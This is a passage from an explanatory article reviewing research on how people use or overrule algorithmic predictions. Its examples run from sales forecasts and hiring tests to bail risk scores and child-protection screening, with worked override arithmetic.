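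To estimate the AI's accuracy for similar people, Behzad and colleagues trained a second model to predict where the first would fail. This second model was right only 66% of the time. The experiment gives little reason to prefer showing people either this estimate or the AI's confidence. The researchers suggest that the estimate helped people calibrate their trust slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the confidence group had the higher average score. They also cite *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, in which Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) found that confidence scores help people calibrate their trust.

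Users also need a realistic idea of their own accuracy. Suppose the user in the earlier example is right 70% of the time but thinks she is right 85% of the time. Even if she knows the model is right 80% of the time, she will keep her own answer in every disagreement and get 70 cases right instead of 80. *Knowing About Knowing* measured this kind of error by asking people how many questions they had got right and subtracting their actual score.

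People have some sense of when they are likely to be right, and they act on it. *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020) found a correlation of 0.48 between participants' confidence and their accuracy. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), each extra point of confidence in their first answer lowered participants' odds of adopting a conflicting answer from the AI by about 42%. This is sensible as long as their confidence is related to their accuracy, but someone who is always very confident will resist the model's good advice as firmly as its bad advice.

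### Explanations

An explanation could help people judge a prediction by showing them which factors the model used. A shopkeeper who sees that a forecast of ice-cream sales leaves out tomorrow's street festival knows to order more. But she still has to estimate how much the festival will add to sales, and an explanation that merely sounds reasonable may reassure her when the model is wrong.

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* tested people when they answered alone, after they saw the AI's answer, and after they saw an explanation. Seeing the AI's answer raised their accuracy considerably, to 49.8%. After the explanation, accuracy was 48.8%, although people had become more confident. The researchers had told them that the AI had been right about 76% of the time in the past, so most would probably have done much better by always following its answer. Judging by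 the published test statistics, there were only about 27 participants, so the experiment could easily have missed a small benefit from the explanation.

Explanations don't always raise confidence either. In the 2020 experiment, people were slightly more confident when they saw an AI's answer, but there was no evidence that adding an explanation raised their confidence further. Suresh and others (2020), cited by Behzad and colleagues, found that giving people too much information about a model made them follow its predictions more often, whether the predictions were correct or not. An explanation with this effect increases people's reliance on a model without helping them recognise its errors.

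Another possibility is to use a model simple enough for people to understand. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) found that people were not necessarily more likely to follow such a model than a complex one whose workings were hidden. The allocators at Tapestry even used their understanding of the simple stocking algorithm to invent reasons for overruling it.

*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues, 2025) tested whether seeing how a model works makes people more willing to use it. The researchers asked 280 people to make 20 forecasts of how many bikes customers would rent in a given hour, using facts such as the temperature, the time and the type of day. Everyone learned that a model's forecasts were off by 80 bikes on average. About half also saw graphs of how each fact changed the model's forecast. Participants could earn a bonus of up to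 £5 for accuracy.

Among participants who had to choose between the model and their own judgement, 63.9% of those who saw the graphs chose the model, compared with 60.2% of those who didn't. Because the sample was small, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from an 11-point fall to an 18-point rise. People who saw the graphs also made slightly smaller errors, averaging 109 bikes compared with 116, but this too could be chance. Bohlen and colleagues estimate that they would have needed 1,289 people to reliably detect an effect on accuracy this small. They also point out that participants saw the graphs only once and may not have studied them. Explanations of individual forecasts, or graphs that people can experiment with, might work better.

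### Letting people adjust the forecast

The same experiment tested whether people are more willing to use a model if they can change its forecasts, as Dietvorst and colleagues had found in 2018. Some participants chose between using the model's forecasts unchanged and not using them at all. Others could move each forecast by up to 50 bikes if they chose the model. A final group saw every forecast without having to choose first, and could change it as much as they liked.

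| What participants could do | Chose the model | Average error in bikes |
|---|---|---|
| Use the forecasts unchanged | 51.1% | 128.3 |
| Change each forecast by up to 50 | 73.9% | 109.5 |
| Change the forecasts freely | no choice to make | 100.0 |

Letting people make small changes to the model's forecasts raised use of the model by 23 percentage points and reduced people's average error by 19 bikes. But their average error was still well above the model's own average error of 80 bikes, even among those who could change the forecasts freely. They would probably have done better on average by leaving the forecasts alone.

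Bohlen and colleagues note that most changes made the forecasts worse. The improvement therefore came mainly from people using a good model they would otherwise have rejected, and less from knowing when to correct it. Some people may have had that skill, since 68 participants beat the model and 67 of them had seen its forecasts. But each participant made only 20 forecasts, so some of the 68 were probably lucky.

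If staff refuse to use an accurate model, a company could reasonably let them make small changes to its forecasts, since keeping each change small limits the damage it can do. If the staff already accept the model, letting them change its forecasts could make the forecasts less accurate. The company can check whether the changes help by keeping the original forecasts and comparing both versions with what happens.

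### Making people decide first

Someone who sees the model's answer immediately may never form an opinion of their own. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) concluded that people over-relied on an AI less often if they had to give their own answer before seeing the AI's. Green and Chen (2019) found that people made better predictions when they recorded their own first. Fogliato, Fazelpour and colleagues (2022), in *Homophily and Incentive Effects in Use of Algorithms*, cite both results as their reason for using this order in their experiment.

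Deciding first lets people compare their own answer with the model's and notice when a case may need more thought. But it can also make them reluctant to change their minds. In the example with 100 cases, suppose a user who would otherwise follow the model every time decides first, and as a result keeps her own answer in half of the disagreements, chosen no better than at random. She avoids some of the model's mistakes, but her total falls from 80 right answers to 75. Reducing over-reliance improves her accuracy only if she gains more right answers by resisting bad advice than she loses by resisting good advice.

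Once people have their own answer, they may also judge the model by how often it agrees with them. A user with poor judgement would then trust a poor model that shares her mistakes. Fogliato and colleagues tested this with 493 people, who predicted whether criminal defendants would be rearrested within three years. In ten difficult cases, the researchers switched between two models of almost identical accuracy so that the prediction shown agreed with the participant's own nine times, five times or once.

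In the next 15 cases, this earlier agreement had little effect on how much people relied on the model. It did make them more confident in their own predictions, but only if nobody had told them the outcomes. Lu and Yin (2021) had found evidence that people treat agreement as a sign that a model is reliable. The results may differ because Lu and Yin looked at disagreements in cases where people felt sure of their answer, whereas Fogliato and colleagues used cases where most people were unsure. Fogliato and colleagues also excluded 369 of their 862 recruits for failing attention checks, and people who pay less attention may be easier to influence.

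### When less aversion is not an improvement

Much of the research on remedies has aimed to get people to use algorithms more. Capogrosso, Treffers and Welpe (2025), in *Interaction Context is Key*, combined 89 results from 32 experiments and found that the remedies reduced algorithm aversion, with an average effect size of 0.23, usually considered small. Changes to the setting in which people use the algorithm worked best (0.55). Promising examples include telling people how many others found the algorithm useful and describing the task as more objective.

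The meta-analysis measured how much the remedies reduced aversion, not whether people made better decisions. When people reject a model that is much better than they are, reducing their aversion should usually improve their decisions, as it did in the bike experiment. But people can't judge whether a particular prediction is right from the number of satisfied users or from a more objective description of the task. Many hospitals kept the first version of Epic's sepsis model for years after it had done badly in Michigan, so its popularity would have been a poor reason for a doubtful nurse to follow its alerts.

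## When can a human reviewer improve on a prediction?

A reviewer makes a model's yes-or-no predictions more accurate only if the model was wrong in more than half of the cases where the reviewer overrules it. This is hard with a good model, because it is seldom wrong. Reviewers have the best chance when they have relevant information that the model lacks, or when they are better at the task than the model is. If the model is better and reviewers make the final decision, they usually make the predictions less accurate.

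### The override formula

Overriding a yes-or-no prediction turns a wrong answer into a right one, or a right answer into a wrong one. Let r be the share of all cases that a reviewer overrides, and q the share of those overrides in which the model was wrong. She corrects r × q of the cases and spoils r × (1 − q), so

final accuracy = model accuracy + r × q − r × (1 − q) = model accuracy + r(2q − 1)

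Suppose a model is right for 80 of 100 loan applicants, and a reviewer overrides ten of its predictions. If four of those ten predictions were wrong, q, the share of overridden predictions that were wrong, is 0.4 and accuracy falls to 78%. If six were wrong, q is 0.6 and accuracy rises to 82%.

A reviewer who picked ten predictions at random would expect to find only two errors. The reviewer who found four was twice as good as chance at spotting the model's mistakes but still made the results worse, so people can do harm by acting on real insight into a model's weaknesses.

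The more accurate the model, the more insight they need:

| Model's accuracy | Errors among predictions picked at random | How far a reviewer must beat chance | Right predictions she can afford to overturn if she catches half the errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | over 1.25 times | under 33% |
| 80% | 20% | over 2.5 times | under 12.5% |
| 95% | 5% | over 10 times | under 2.6% |
| 99% | 1% | over 50 times | under 0.5% |

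A model with 95% accuracy makes 50 errors in 1,000 cases. A reviewer who corrects 25 of them doesn't improve overall accuracy if she also overturns 25 of the 950 correct predictions.

This calculation assumes that all errors are equally bad. Suppose a bank's model clears or blocks card payments, and letting a fraudulent payment through costs nine times as much as blocking an honest one. The rule for setting the model's threshold then applies to overrides too.

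If missing a fraud costs a bank nine times as much as blocking an honest payment, a reviewer who blocks payments that the model cleared saves the bank money when more than 1/(1 + 9), or one in ten, of them are fraudulent. If she blocks 100 and 20 are frauds, she has corrected 20 errors and made 80, but saved the bank 20 × 9 − 80, or 100 times the cost of blocking one honest payment. When she releases payments that the model blocked, more than nine in ten must be honest for the bank to save money.

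Unequal costs don't always justify overruling the model, however. If the builders have already set the threshold to reflect these costs, the model clears only payments with less than a 10% estimated chance of fraud. The reviewer then needs a reason to think that a particular payment is riskier than estimated.

A reviewer's change to a numerical forecast reduces the error if it is in the right direction and less than twice the size of the original error. For example, if a shop's model forecasts sales of 600 and actual sales are 660, any revised forecast between 600 and 720 is closer.

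### What the reviewer knows

A reviewer can seldom tell which predictions to overrule by rereading the model's data. Suppose a well-fitted model predicts that an applicant will repay a loan whenever it estimates the chance at more than 50%. Of the applicants with an estimate of 55%, 45% will fail to repay. These are among the model's weakest predictions, yet a reviewer who overturned them all would be wrong more often than right. She can't find a group in the same data for which the model is usually wrong, because a well-fitted model would already predict the opposite for that group.

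A model may miss a combination of facts that an expert notices, or conditions may have changed since the builders fitted it. The psychologists Goldberg studied had some insight of this kind, but their inconsistency reduced their accuracy more than the insight raised it. If an expert finds a group of cases that the model usually gets wrong, the builders can often correct the model, which helps with every such case.

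Private information is different, because even a perfectly fitted model can't use a fact that it doesn't have. The fact also has to be informative enough. Suppose a loan officer hears things about applicants' jobs that aren't in their files, and that she hears bad news in 30% of the cases where a prediction of repayment is wrong and 5% of those where it is right. She overrules the model whenever she hears it. Out of 1,000 such predictions:

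| | Model with 80% accuracy | Model with 95% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Bad news, and the model is wrong | 60 | 15 |
| Bad news, and the model is right | 40 | about 48 |
| Share of overrides that are correct (q) | 60% | 24% |
| Accuracy after the overrides | 82% | about 92% |

The same news is six times as common when either model is wrong as when it is right. That is enough to justify overruling the weaker model, whose odds of being right are 4 to 1, but falls far short for the stronger model, whose odds are 19 to 1. A broken leg would be strong enough evidence to overrule either model.

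If officers often hear news that the model lacks, the bank could record it and let the model use it. A reviewer can improve most on a prediction when the relevant facts are too new, too rare or too awkward to record.

### People and AI together

Researchers call it synergy when a person and a model together outperform whichever of them does better alone. This is a stricter test than whether the model helps the person. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together.

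They used Hedges' g, which is Cohen's d with a correction for small samples. A negative g means that the combination did worse than the standard of comparison:

| Comparison | Average effect (g) |
|---|---|
| With people alone | 0.64 |
| With the better of people and AI | −0.23 |
| The same, for tasks that involved a decision | −0.27 |
| The same, for tasks that involved creating something | 0.19 (unclear) |
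| The same, where people were better than AI | 0.46 |
| The same, where AI was better than people | −0.54 |

AI usually helped people, but on average the stronger of the two would have done better alone. Participants either chose from a fixed set of options (decision tasks, which include predictions) or produced something open-ended, such as text or a picture (creation tasks).

The results varied widely between experiments, so the average is a poor guide to any one use of AI. Researchers also seem to have published favourable comparisons with people alone more readily than unfavourable ones, which may have inflated the 0.64. Vaccaro and colleagues found no clear sign of this bias in the comparison with the better of the person alone and the AI alone.

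One set of experiments in the review used the same design for several tasks, with an AI that was right 73% of the time in both of these:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classify pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Participants who judged the hotel reviews alone did little better than chance. If their errors and the AI's were independent, the AI would have been wrong in only 31% of the cases where they disagreed with it, so overruling it every time they disagreed would have been a mistake. The same calculation with the accuracies from the bird task, and a choice between two answers, gives 61%.

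People who overrule the AI whenever they disagree with it are only as accurate as they would be alone, which was 81% on the bird task. To reach 90%, participants had to recognise when the AI was right and they were wrong. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust their own answer. This is plausible, but the pooled results show only that synergy was more common when people were better than the AI, not why.

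In over 95% of the systems reviewed, people made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so the results provide little evidence about other ways of dividing the work. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of the task to people and AI in advance. Their four results showed synergy on average, but with so few, this could easily be chance.

The experiments may also underestimate what reviewers can do at work, where they may have information the model lacks. When people and AI judge the same hotel review, the people have no private information. On the other hand, the experiments came out between January 2020 and June 2023, and many current models are more accurate and therefore harder to improve on. Synergy may now be rarer in tasks where people have no additional facts.

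Some newer evidence is more favourable to reviewers. Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) describes a field experiment by Tian Lu in which loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when encouraged to question the AI's recommendations than when they accepted them automatically. Unlike participants who judge hotel reviews from strangers, loan officers may know things about a borrower or a local business that the AI doesn't. But encouraging staff to question a model won't help if they can't tell which recommendations are wrong.

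### Learning from the outcomes

Reviewers might get better at choosing when to overrule a model if they learned what happened afterwards. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human-AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the 74 studies behind Vaccaro and colleagues' review and found that most gave participants little chance to learn. A typical experiment had one session with about 30 cases, no practice and no feedback on the right answers. Only ten studies gave that feedback.

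The table shows the average synergy, with the range in which the true value probably lies:

| Results | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) |
| Only those where people saw explanations of the AI's answers | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) |

Across all the results, there was weak evidence that feedback made a difference, with the data about 2.4 times as likely if it did as if it didn't. The evidence was stronger among the results with explanations, where the data were 21 times as likely if feedback made a difference. Without explanations, there was no sign that it did. Berger and colleagues think explanations help only when people can check them against outcomes and learn how reliable the AI is.

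This is a promising idea, but a comparison between studies can't establish it. None of the 74 studies gave feedback to one group and withheld it from another. Those that gave feedback may also have used easier tasks, better-paid participants or an AI with more obvious mistakes. Berger and colleagues repeated the analysis with each factor from the original review and got the same pattern, but this can't account for differences that nobody recorded. The figure of 0.30 also comes from only 24 results in those ten studies, so a few unusual experiments could have produced it.

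Raji and Liu (2025) give a more general reason for caution in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*. They argue that experiments on prediction tools rely on simplified assumptions about how people make decisions, so the details of an experiment's design can affect its result.

Feedback alone does not guarantee that people will improve on a prediction. In the 2015 experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, it turned people against the better forecaster. Behzad and colleagues told all their participants the right answer after every case, but only those who also saw how reliable the AI was likely to be in that case scored higher, on average, than the AI alone. This fits the idea that people need both the outcomes and some way to tell good predictions from bad ones. A direct test would give everyone the same task and the same AI, but tell only a random half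 how each case turned out.

### Managers who adjust sales forecasts

Business managers often have information that forecasting software lacks. Software that forecasts a biscuit's sales from its past sales may have no record that the company will halve the price next month. *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (2009) examined how well managers use such knowledge. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues collected more than 60,000 forecasts from a drug company, a food company, a maker of cleaning products and a retailer. In each company, software produced a forecast for every product, and staff could then change it.

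Fildes and colleagues found that human reviewers' changes to predictions improved accuracy in three of the four companies they studied. Large changes tended to help, while small ones often did not. Upward changes were less likely to help than downward ones and more often went in the wrong direction.

An earlier version of the study, *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006), gives detailed figures for the three manufacturers. Errors are percentages of actual sales:

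| | Managers raised the forecast | Managers lowered the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Number of forecasts | 4,013 | 3,392 |
| Wrong direction | 34% | 28% |
| Right direction, but too far | 32% | 25% |
| Right direction, but not far enough | 34% | 47% |
| Average error before the change | 29.1% | 46.9% |
| Average error after the change | 39.6% | 26.6% |
| Median error before the change | 20.2% | 20.7% |
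| Median error after the change | 17.6% | 15.7% |

When managers raised a forecast, they chose the right direction about two thirds of the time, but the average error still rose by more than ten percentage points. They often raised the forecast by far too much. The median error fell, which suggests that a minority of very bad changes caused most of the increase in the average.

Part of the difference between raising and lowering forecasts comes from how the researchers measured error. If a company forecasts 600 sales and makes 300, the error is 100%. If it forecasts 300 and makes 600, the error is 50%. A forecast that is too high therefore counts as a bigger error than one that is too low by the same amount. But this can't explain why managers also got the direction wrong more often when they raised forecasts.

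Fildes and Goodwin (2007), in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, blame optimism, encouraged by enthusiastic colleagues in sales and marketing. They found no evidence that managers were right about a promotion but expected its effect a month too early. When managers had changed a forecast in the wrong direction, whether up or down, 43% of the upward changes in the following period were also wrong.

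The size of a change was a useful clue to the quality of the information behind it. When managers raised a forecast, 74% of the larger changes and 55% of the smaller ones were in the right direction. When they lowered it, the figures were 79% and 63%. Fildes and Goodwin suggest that managers need a good reason to risk a large change in front of their bosses, while some small changes only show that somebody has looked at the forecast. The drug company held 17 review meetings a month, which took about 80 hours of managers' time.

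Across the three manufacturers, the changes reduced the average error by 3.6 percentage points. If the companies had allowed only downward changes, the reduction would have been about 9 points, based on the 2006 figures. Fildes and Goodwin give over 20 points, but this matches the gain on the lowered forecasts alone. A ban on raising forecasts would be impractical, because forecasts sometimes need to be raised to account for events such as a planned price cut.

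The researchers tested a milder remedy on later forecasts that they had set aside. Halving every upward change reduced the average error from 42.5% to 38.1%, but halving the downward changes raised it from 29.8% to 49.3%. A company that wants to restrain its managers should therefore first find out which of their changes make the forecasts worse.

The managers may have succeeded partly because the software was poor and left them more to correct. Fildes and colleagues describe its forecasting methods as far from best practice. For the forecasts that managers lowered, repeating the previous month's sales would have given an average error of 41.4%, lower than the software's 46.9%. The managers' final error of 26.6% was much lower than either, so they probably had useful information as well.

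The retailer's upward changes seemed to make its forecasts much worse, raising the average error from 32% to 65%. But Fildes and Goodwin found that its forecasters often wanted enough stock to avoid running out, so they raised the forecast to a level that sales were unlikely to exceed. It was therefore unfair to judge those figures as forecasts of expected sales. Calling them forecasts was still a problem, because other managers could easily mistake them for estimates of expected sales.

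*Forecast value added in demand planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, 2025) analysed about 147,000 forecasts from six studies. Managers' changes to forecasts typically improved accuracy and reduced bias for only just over half of the products, though the results varied between datasets.

### Recruiters who overrule a hiring test

In *Discretion in Hiring* (2018), Hoffman, Kahn and Li studied 15 firms that introduced an online test for applicants to simple service jobs, similar to data entry or call-centre work. An algorithm used the answers to rate each applicant green (most promising), yellow or red (least promising). The firms encouraged recruiters to consider the rating but let them hire whomever they preferred.

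The main outcome was how long recruits stayed. Turnover was expensive because recruits spent their first weeks in paid training, and half of those who left did so within 99 days. After a firm introduced the test, its recruits stayed about 25% longer. Recruiters evidently found the test useful, but they still often overruled it.

For each hire, the researchers counted one exception for every better-rated applicant the recruiter passed over. Suppose three green and two yellow applicants compete for two jobs, and the recruiter hires one of each. The yellow hire was chosen over two greens, which makes two exceptions. Hiring both yellows would have made six, the maximum, so the exception rate is 2/6, or 33%. The average rate was 22%.

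A high exception rate could mean that a recruiter learns a lot from interviews, or that she is prejudiced or overconfident. If good information were the main reason for exceptions, recruiters who made more of them should have found better workers, but they found worse ones. When a recruiter's exception rate was one standard deviation higher (about ten percentage points), her recruits stayed about 6% less time. This was true even among recruiters at the same location with similar applicants.

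Hoffman and colleagues also looked at applicants whom a recruiter had passed over one month and hired later. When the recruiter had hired a red applicant first, the greens hired later stayed about 14% longer than the red, and the yellows about 12% longer. When the recruiter had hired a yellow first, the greens stayed about 4% longer, but this difference could be due to chance. The applicants hired later may have been better than the others the recruiter passed over, so the comparison isn't perfect.

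Recruiters might reasonably prefer a faster worker even if that person would leave sooner. But the researchers, who had data on output per hour for about a quarter of recruits, found no evidence that recruiters who made more exceptions hired more productive people.

The study has two important weaknesses. The data didn't include job offers, so a recruiter would seem to have overruled the test if she hired a yellow applicant after every green one had turned her down. The main result held in cases with at least as many green applicants as jobs, which makes this explanation less likely. Recruiters also weren't assigned at random to make more or fewer exceptions, so those who made many may have differed in other ways.

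Even if frequent exceptions are harmful, occasional ones may help. A recruiter who overrules the test twice a year may have good reasons both times. Hoffman and colleagues also warn that managers' judgement may be more valuable for complex jobs or teamwork. The recruiters in their study generally didn't supervise the people they hired, so they had little chance to discover their mistakes.

### Buyers who knew something about new products

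Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power*, avoided these weaknesses by randomising what happened to the overrides. They worked with an American car parts retailer whose algorithm forecast demand for each part in each store from local car registrations, the weather and the product's history. The algorithm flagged poor sellers for removal from the shelves, but the company's buyers rejected more than half of these recommendations and kept the products.

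George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021) describes the experiment, which lasted 12 months and covered more than 30,000 products. The company followed the buyers' overrides in some stores and ignored them in others, chosen at random. The stores where it followed the overrides were 5.77% less profitable.

For new products, whose sales were still growing, the overrides instead increased profitability by more than 23%. The algorithm did better with established and declining products, which made up the vast majority of the range.

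Buyers' private information could explain this pattern. A new part has little sales history for an algorithm to use. While a car is under warranty, its owner usually gets replacement parts from a dealer, who buys them from the manufacturer. The manufacturer therefore learns which parts are failing long before an independent shop does. The researchers learned in interviews that buyers often talk to these manufacturers. The experiment didn't vary what the buyers knew, so it can't prove that these conversations produced the pattern. But the buyers' general skill or confidence would not explain why they did well only with new products.

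The researchers suggest that buyers could choose which products to stock while the algorithm decides how many each store gets. Buyers would then contribute what they have learned from suppliers without having to second-guess thousands of recommendations.

Managers may also have information about their staff that an algorithm lacks. Ferreira and Cermeño León (2026), in *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity*, ran a field experiment at Peru's environmental enforcement agency, where either managers or an algorithm gave analysts their lists of cases. The share of cases that analysts completed on time was five percentage points lower with the algorithm's lists. The algorithm assigned work rather than making predictions, so the experiment didn't test the override formula. But it shows that replacing a manager's judgement can lead to worse results when she has good reasons for her choices.

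A company usually can't tell from its reviewers' explanations whether their overrides help, because a confident buyer may sound much the same with or without good information. If a wrong decision would do no serious harm, the company can find out by ignoring a random share of the overrides, as in the car-parts experiment. Doing this separately for new and established products, or for large and small changes, can also show where the overrides help.

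## What happened when judges and caseworkers could overrule a risk score?

In one large American city, nine out of ten judges did worse than the risk score when they overruled it. Child-protection workers have done better. In one county, they investigated high-risk families even when a technical fault had made the score too low. In another, children had fewer hospital visits linked to abuse or neglect when workers could see a score and were free to ignore it.

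### What a pretrial risk score predicts

After an arrest in the United States, a judge usually decides whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. The Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides how algorithms and humans interact in judges decisions about bail* explains that this decision is essentially a prediction of what the defendant will do. A pretrial risk score estimates the chance that a released defendant will miss a court date or be arrested again, either of which researchers call pretrial misconduct.

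Nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released. Suppose 100 defendants have the same score, and a judge releases 60 of them, of whom 12 commit misconduct. If the other 40 would have committed misconduct at the same rate, the rate for the whole group is 20%. If the judge had good reason to worry about the people she detained, and half of them would have committed misconduct, the rate is 32%. Releasing some of those 40 on an algorithm's advice would be much riskier in the second case, but the court's records are consistent with both.

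*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) compared an algorithm with judges in New York City. Some judges there release more people than others, although all see similar defendants. The researchers took the people whom lenient judges had released, whose outcomes were known, and had the algorithm choose the riskiest of them to detain until it had released as few people as a stricter judge. They could then compare the algorithm's extra detentions with the stricter judge's.

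Simulations by Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues suggested that an algorithm could prevent up to about a quarter of the crimes committed by defendants awaiting trial without jailing more people, or reduce jailing by up to about two fifths without increasing crime. In an earlier version of their paper (2017), they also trained an algorithm to predict the judges' decisions, and concluded that judges often respond to noise as if it were a useful signal.

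A court would get these gains only if it followed the algorithm. Real courts gave the score to a judge, who could ignore it.

### Kentucky and Virginia

In 2011 Kentucky required judges to consider risk scores in bail decisions. Megan Stevenson, who studies law and economics, found in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) that judges changed how they set bail but released only slightly more people, and that they gradually returned to their old habits. Missed court dates and new crimes also increased. Stevenson and Doleac (2018), in a brief on Kentucky and Virginia, stress that the tools' effects depend on how judges use them.

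Virginia used risk scores for a different decision, sentencing after a felony conviction. In an early version of their study, Stevenson and Doleac (2019) reported that defendants with higher scores got longer sentences and those with lower scores got shorter ones. Yet Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found no detectable gain in public safety or fall in incarceration.

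Virginia's judges departed from the recommendations systematically, which suggests that they had aims besides preventing crime. They tended to be lenient with young defendants, who reoffend more often but whom many people consider less to blame. A judge may agree that a 19-year-old will probably reoffend and still think a long sentence would be unjust, but under the override formula her leniency counts as overriding a correct prediction.

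Judges may also follow a recommendation for reasons other than its accuracy. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* studies a natural experiment in which bail judges received explicit recommendations in some cases but not in others. For defendants near the borderline, a lenient recommendation made lenient decisions 30–40% more common. Albright thinks recommendations change the consequences of a decision for the judge. If a released defendant commits a crime, for example, a judge who followed a recommendation can defend the decision by pointing to the recommendation.

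Elections seem to have a similar effect. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that just before a vote, judges seeking re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct by defendants hardly changed.

The same score can lead to different treatment if some judges follow lenient recommendations more often than other judges do. In an older draft, Albright (2023) reported that lenient recommendations widened the gap in lenient bail between Black and white defendants with identical scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, describe two causes that Albright identified in Kentucky. Judges in whiter counties followed the recommendations more often, and judges overrode low and moderate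 risk ratings more often for Black defendants.

In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre (2026) reviewed research from several disciplines on algorithms in criminal courts and concluded that the algorithms have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

### Judges who beat the algorithm

Even if the average effect is small, some judges could be improving on the score while others make things worse. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, looked for both kinds of judge in a large mid-Atlantic city, one of the first in the country to introduce a pretrial score. Bail judges there may consider only facts that bear on the risk of misconduct, so leniency towards the young is less likely to explain overrides there than in Virginia.

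A strict judge sees less misconduct than a lenient one because she releases fewer people, so the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. If a judge released 70% of defendants, they estimated the misconduct that would have occurred if she had released the 70% with the lowest risk scores. Some of those people were defendants she had detained, so the researchers extrapolated their outcomes from the misconduct that different judges saw among people with similar scores. They relied on the nearly random assignment of defendants to judges.

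On average, judges' overrides raised the rate of misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% would have done better to choose their overrides by flipping a coin. Another 20% or so did worse than the algorithm even though they had some ability to spot its mistakes, because they also overturned too many correct predictions. The remaining 10% did better than the algorithm.

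The successful judges had similar demographics, politics and experience to the others, and released similar shares of defendants. They also overrode the algorithm about as often, and for defendants who looked similar on paper. The one notable difference was that they were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

The successful judges seem to have made better use of private information. The researchers built a second algorithm that predicted each group's decisions from the recorded facts alone. The successful judges did better than the algorithm's predictions of their decisions, while the other judges did worse. Most of Goldberg's psychologists also did worse than the formulas fitted to their own ratings.

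The less successful judges gave too much weight to facts that predict little about risk, such as an address in another state, and too little to some that predict more. They also overreacted when a defendant in another case was arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, becoming much more likely to detain low-risk people, with no detectable benefit. In a survey about setting money bail, they said they gave far more importance than the successful judges did to demographic factors such as race, and less to mental health, drug use and whether the defendant could pay.

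The researchers call this evidence on the judges' reasoning suggestive. Their main result is stronger, and it held when they filled in the missing outcomes in several ways and when they counted only missed court dates or only new crimes. But it comes from one city and supports only that city's algorithm.

### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

Dane County, Wisconsin, tested a risk score by showing it to a judge in randomly chosen cases. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues analysed interim data on 1,891 cases in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), using a slightly updated version of the data that Imai and colleagues had first analysed.

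The county used the Public Safety Assessment, which rates defendants' risk of missing court and their risk of committing a new crime on separate six-level scales. It also flags those at risk of committing a violent crime. The assessment uses age and criminal history, but not race or gender. A formula then combines the ratings with local policy to recommend either cash bail, which defendants must pay to get out, or release on a signature.

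| What the judge did | Without seeing the score | After seeing the score |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Allowed release on a signature when the formula recommended cash bail | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Set cash bail when the formula recommended release on a signature | 9.4% | 7.4% |

The judge agreed with the recommendation slightly more often after seeing it, but set cash bail about equally often, in roughly 25% of cases.

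Randomisation makes it possible to tell whether the judge's decisions improved, even with outcomes missing. The two groups contain about the same share of people who would behave well after release on a signature. If fewer of these people got that release in one group, the rest must have faced cash bail. Suppose each group has 1,000 defendants:

| | Without the score | With the score |
|---|---|---|
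| Released on a signature and behaved well | 570 | 560 |
| Released on a signature and committed misconduct | 150 | 140 |

With the score, the judge made ten fewer mistaken releases. But ten more well-behaved people must have faced cash bail unnecessarily, so the total number of errors stayed the same. In the real data, too, the score made no clear difference to the judge's errors, and the estimates were fairly precise.

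Ben-Michael and colleagues also asked what would have happened if the county had followed every recommendation. They could calculate only a range, but it was clear that the formula would have imposed more unnecessary cash bail. For missed court dates, the judge alone was clearly preferable if an unnecessary cash bail was considered at least 1.63 times as bad as a mistaken release. For violent crime, the threshold was 0.35 times. Llama 3, a language model from 2024, was also harsher than the judge when given the same facts as the formula.

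This study and the one from the mid-Atlantic city tested different things, so their results may not conflict. Angelova and colleagues compared judge and algorithm at the same release rate, which tests how well each tells risky defendants from safe ones. Dane County's formula recommended cash bail in about 36% of cases, far more often than the judge set it. Its recommendations could therefore do badly because the county had set the threshold in the wrong place, even if the scores ranked defendants well. The trial also evaluated only one judge, who may have been unusually good. Ben-Michael and colleagues present their interim results as an illustration of their method, not as the trial's final results.

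### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, workers on a child-protection hotline decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. Since August 2016 they have had the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which summarises hundreds of items from public records, such as earlier reports, criminal history and use of public services.

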